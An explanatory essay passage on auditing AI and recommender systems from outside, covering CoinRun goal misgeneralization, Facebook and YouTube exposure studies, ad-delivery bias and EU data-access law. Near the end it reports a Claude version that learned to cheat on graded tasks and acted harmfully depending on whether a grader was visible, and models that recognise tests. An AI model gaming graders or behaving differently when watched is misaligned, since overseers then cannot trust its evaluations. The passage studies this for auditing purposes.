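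The agent's score alone could have hidden this. In a repetition of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), the agent collected the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, and a baseline agent collected it in 55.50%. A character crossing the level often bumps into the coin by accident, so most of the first figure is weak evidence of what the agent was pursuing. Without the baseline, it might have looked like a moderate preference for coins.

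The agent could still have been either running right or heading for the wall, since both explanations fitted its behaviour. To test which was correct, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and every time it passed through and kept going right.

They also looked inside the network. One part, the actor, chooses the moves, and another, the critic, predicts future reward so that training can adjust the actor. The critic's predictions were highest just before the wall, and adding a coin to the picture did not discernibly change them. So the two parts had learned different substitutes for the coin. An outsider who saw only the agent's moves would have found out about the running but not about what the critic had learned.

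None of these tests shows why the agent learned to run right. The algorithm might have been unable to learn to seek a small object, or the training levels might not have required it to. Langosco and colleagues could distinguish these explanations because they could train new agents. They placed the coin at random in a fixed share of the training levels, from none up to 20%. Even 2% made the agents much better at going for the coin, and larger shares helped more. A reader of *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021), the researchers' own post about the work, estimated from its chart that 2% cut the rate of running past the coin to about a third. The same reader noticed that agents trained with more randomly placed coins died or got stuck more often.

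The algorithm and the reward rule were the same in all these runs, so the levels made the difference. Another replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), found that scattering coins across only the rightmost 20% of the level during training was enough to make the agent seek them anywhere. The original levels had left the goal ambiguous, and a little variety in the coins' position resolved the ambiguity.

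The algorithm was still partly responsible. The original levels rewarded running right and seeking the coin equally, so something in the algorithm must have favoured running right. This is another case of underspecification. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) shows that changing the training procedure can help too. In one of its tasks, a mouse looks for cheese that is nearly always in the corner of a maze, and only 1% of the available levels distinguish reaching the cheese from reaching the corner. Agents trained on randomly drawn levels learned to go to the corner, but agents learned to seek the cheese when the procedure favoured levels with high *regret*, the gap between the best possible reward and the reward the agent got. An agent that runs to an empty corner has high regret, so this procedure made it train far more often on levels where the cheese was elsewhere.

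An auditor who knows the training data can learn something about the algorithm by varying the inputs. In another maze, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow line, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the yellow gem in 89% of 102 trials. Nothing in the training levels or the reward favoured colour over shape, and the researchers' results held across random seeds, so the preference must have come from the algorithm. Someone with only the finished agent could have observed the same preference but couldn't have ruled out that red lines had been penalised in training.

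### Separating a feed from its users

A game-playing agent acts alone, whereas what people see on a social network depends both on the company's ranking program and on their own choices. Counting clicks on a program's recommendations probably overstates their effect. *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (2015) reports that, based on such counts, recommendations account for roughly 10–30% of websites' activity and revenue. But a shopper who looks at winter gloves on Amazon and clicks on a recommended hat may well have searched for a hat anyway. To measure what the recommendation caused, a researcher has to estimate what the shopper would have done without it.

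Bakshy, Messing and Adamic worked for Facebook, so they had much better data for *Exposure to ideologically diverse news and opinion on Facebook* (2015) than outsiders usually get. They studied 10.1 million American users who had stated their politics on their profiles. For each news story over six months, they could see whether a user's friends had shared it, whether it had appeared in the user's feed, and whether the user had clicked on it. This let them compare how much each stage reduced users' exposure to news from the opposing political side.

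If users had received serious news from random people on Facebook, liberals would have got 45% of it from the other side and conservatives 40%. Of the serious news their friends shared, 24% came from the other side for liberals and 35% for conservatives. Facebook's ranking then made liberals 8% less likely, and conservatives 5% less likely, to see a story from the other side than one from their own. Users' choices about what to click reduced their exposure to the other side further, by 6% for liberals and 17% for conservatives.

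Bakshy and colleagues conclude that people's choices limited their exposure more than the algorithm did. This was true of the conservatives in the study, but for liberals ranking had a slightly larger effect than clicking. The choice of friends mattered much more than either, especially for liberals.

The effects of ranking and users' choices are also hard to separate in these data. The ranking depended partly on which websites a user had clicked on before, so some of its effect came from the user's earlier choices. People also click more on stories near the top of the feed. The researchers adjusted for position but didn't change anyone's ranking. An experiment that gave some users an unranked feed would have provided better evidence. Users who state their politics on their profiles also may not behave like those who don't.

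### Bots with real people's histories

Researchers outside YouTube had studied its recommendations in two ways. Some used records of real users' browsing, which show what people watched but not what YouTube would have chosen for them. Others used bots that click on whatever YouTube recommends, which show where the recommendations lead but not what a real person would have watched instead. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) combined the two methods.

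The researchers selected 125 viewing histories from the browsing records of 87,988 Americans, most of them from people who watched a lot of far-right news. For each history, four bots with their own YouTube accounts watched the same 60 videos, so that YouTube had the same information about all four. One bot then watched the next 60 videos that the real person had watched. The other three followed rules, with one always taking the top recommendation in the sidebar, another a random video from the sidebar, and the last a random video from the homepage. The researchers repeated this two or three times for most histories, because YouTube's recommendations vary even between accounts with identical histories.

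Each video got a partisanship score based on its channel, with 0 for the centre, and a score above about 0.16 counted as far-right. The researchers then calculated

preference = partisanship of the real history − partisanship of the recommended path

A positive result means the person watched more partisan videos than YouTube would have chosen. The estimated baseline was 0.029 for the top sidebar recommendation, 0.016 for a random one and 0.047 for the homepage. The gap was larger for people who had watched more far-right videos and small for people who mostly watched centrist news. So YouTube's recommendations were on average more moderate than the choices of its most partisan users.

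The same method helped explain why people who watch several highly partisan videos in a row tend to watch more of them later. After such a burst, the gap between what people actually watched and the recommended path widened. The later videos therefore seem to reflect a change in what the person wanted, rather than YouTube overreacting to the first few.

In a second experiment, bots watched far-right videos and then switched to videos from the history of someone who watched moderate ones. The far-right recommendations disappeared from the sidebar after about 30 moderate videos, whether the bot had watched 30 far-right videos or 120. A few far-right recommendations remained on the homepage after 90 moderate videos, and the homepage changed more slowly for bots with the longer far-right history.

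This is a clever design, but it doesn't measure preference alone. The real person's next 60 videos may include some that YouTube recommended, so part of YouTube's influence is counted as the user's preference. Random clicking can also miss an interaction between the recommendations and the preference. Suppose one video in fifteen on a homepage is extreme. A bot that picks at random will seldom watch it, while a person who always picks the most extreme video on offer will watch it every time. The person's viewing then depends on both YouTube's list and their preference, but subtracting one path from the other will attribute the whole difference to preference.

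Other researchers have changed the ranking themselves. In 2025 Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues reported an experiment with 1,256 users of X who installed a browser extension before the 2024 American election. For ten days the extension reordered their feeds, moving posts that expressed hostility to the other party either up or down. The researchers didn't need X's permission to do this. The reordering changed how warmly people felt towards the other party by about two points on a 100-point scale. This is good evidence that a feed's order can affect its users, but it doesn't show how X's own program learned to rank posts.

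### Adverts with the same target audience

An advertiser on Facebook chooses an audience, and Facebook then decides which members of that audience see the advert. In *Discrimination through optimization* (2019), Ali, Korolova and colleagues tested this second step by spending more than $8,500 on hundreds of adverts, changing one thing at a time while keeping the target audience the same.

An advert for bodybuilding could reach an audience of over 80% men, while one for cosmetics could reach an audience of over 90% women. Real job adverts also reached skewed audiences when the researchers asked Facebook to aim for clicks.

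| Job advertised | Most uneven result |
|---|---|
| Lumber industry | 90% men, 72% white |
| Supermarket cashier | 85% women |
| Taxi company | 75% Black |

Several things could have caused this, and Ali and colleagues designed further tests to separate them. Facebook holds an auction each time it has space for an advert, so other advertisers' bids affect who sees a given advert. When the researchers ran identical adverts with different budgets, men made up over 55% of the audience at very low budgets and under 45% at high ones. This is probably because other advertisers pay more to reach women, so adverts with low budgets lose those auctions. This part of the effect comes from the market rather than the advert's content.

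Facebook might also have been learning from its users' clicks. If men clicked on the first few bodybuilding adverts and women didn't, it could have started showing the advert to more men. To test this, the researchers made stereotypically male and female pictures more than 98% transparent, so that people saw only a white square but a computer could still read the picture. The hidden pictures still affected who received the adverts. Viewers couldn't have been reacting to pictures they couldn't see, so Facebook must have been classifying the images automatically and predicting whom they would interest.

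Changing the inputs can reveal little more than this. The test established that an automatic classification contributed to the unequal delivery, and it ruled out viewers' reactions to the test adverts as the cause. It couldn't show how Facebook's program had come to associate certain pictures with men. The most likely source is past clicks, since platforms use records of how people responded to earlier adverts to decide where to send new ones. In that case, the origin would be feedback, even though reactions to the test adverts didn't contribute. But Facebook's engineers could also have trained the program on labelled data or chosen an objective that exaggerated a small difference in interest.

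Ali and colleagues say that their results apply to their own adverts, not to job adverts in general. The results still mattered to a lawsuit that the American housing department had brought against Facebook over discrimination in housing adverts. Facebook had replied that there was no evidence that its delivery system played a role. An audit was enough to answer that, because the question was whether the system delivered adverts unequally, not how it had learned to.

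### Systems that change or recognise a test

A within-machine comparison depends on the machine staying the same throughout. Companies update their products frequently, often without announcing it, and a recommender also changes as people use it. An auditor who tests one wording in March and another in April may be comparing two different systems. The best protection is to run all the conditions at once, as Hosseinmardi and colleagues did with their four bots.

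Running conditions at the same time doesn't help an auditor study earlier versions of a system. YouTube changed its recommendations substantially in 2019 and claimed that this had reduced viewing of borderline content and harmful misinformation by 50–70%. Hosseinmardi and colleagues ran their bots in early 2023, so we can't tell from their results whether earlier complaints about radicalisation were wrong or YouTube had fixed the problem. As they point out, nobody outside the company can recreate the old system. Their bots also compressed months of viewing into two or three days, and YouTube might respond differently to a person watching at a normal speed.

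A system may also behave differently because it is being tested. The version of Claude that learned to cheat on graded tasks helped with a terrorist plot only when it knew about a grader and could see it, so an auditor who gave it only ordinary requests would have judged it safe. An auditor could also wrongly judge a model safe if it behaves well only when it suspects a test.

Language models are fairly good at recognising tests. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues showed models a mixture of test conversations and real ones. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. People would do so 92% of the time. An auditor can therefore no longer assume that a model treats an artificial scenario as real, though the result doesn't show that recognising a test changed the model's behaviour. Copying genuine conversations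 helps, much as copying real viewing histories made the YouTube bots more realistic.

### What more access would add

An auditor could learn something different from each kind of access. With the training data, they could check whether the examples fit more than one rule. Anyone who looked through the original CoinRun levels would have noticed that the coin was always on the right. With checkpoints, they could see when a behaviour appeared, and so which stages of training to investigate. By retraining the system, they could test whether a suspected cause made a difference. In Facebook's case, that would mean training the advert program without past clicks, or with a different objective, and sending it the same transparent pictures.

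Open models such as Ai2's OLMo already allow much of this. Comparing two *PolyPythias* models of the same size, which differ only in their seeds, gives the same kind of evidence as a retraining experiment. But most open models are smaller than commercial ones, and findings about them may not carry over.

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, researchers can ask a national regulator to approve a request for a platform's internal data. The detailed rules for these requests took effect on 29 October 2025. Requests can cover platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as very large, which generally means at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The research must concern *systemic risks*, such as threats to elections or fundamental rights, or what platforms do to reduce them. The researchers must be independent of commercial interests and able to keep the data secure.

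The rules list several kinds of data that would have helped in the audits of Facebook and YouTube, including the data platforms use to personalise recommendations, information about how they target adverts, and the results of tests on new features. Test results may be the most valuable for finding causes, because platforms routinely give different versions of a program to randomly chosen users. An outsider could use those results to compare two ranking algorithms on the same people at the same time, which Bakshy and colleagues did not do even from inside Facebook. A platform can ask the regulator to change a request that would endanger security or reveal trade secrets, so researchers won't always get the data they want.

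A separate part of the law requires these platforms to let researchers use data that are already public. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing this access.

The Digital Services Act gives researchers a right to data, but not to have a model retrained or to receive its checkpoints. It applies to a chatbot only if the chatbot is part of a service that the Commission has designated. The EU's AI Act requires companies that make general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of the content they trained on. An auditor might learn from a summary that a company used web forums, but not which posts it used, so the auditor can't remove those posts and retrain the model.
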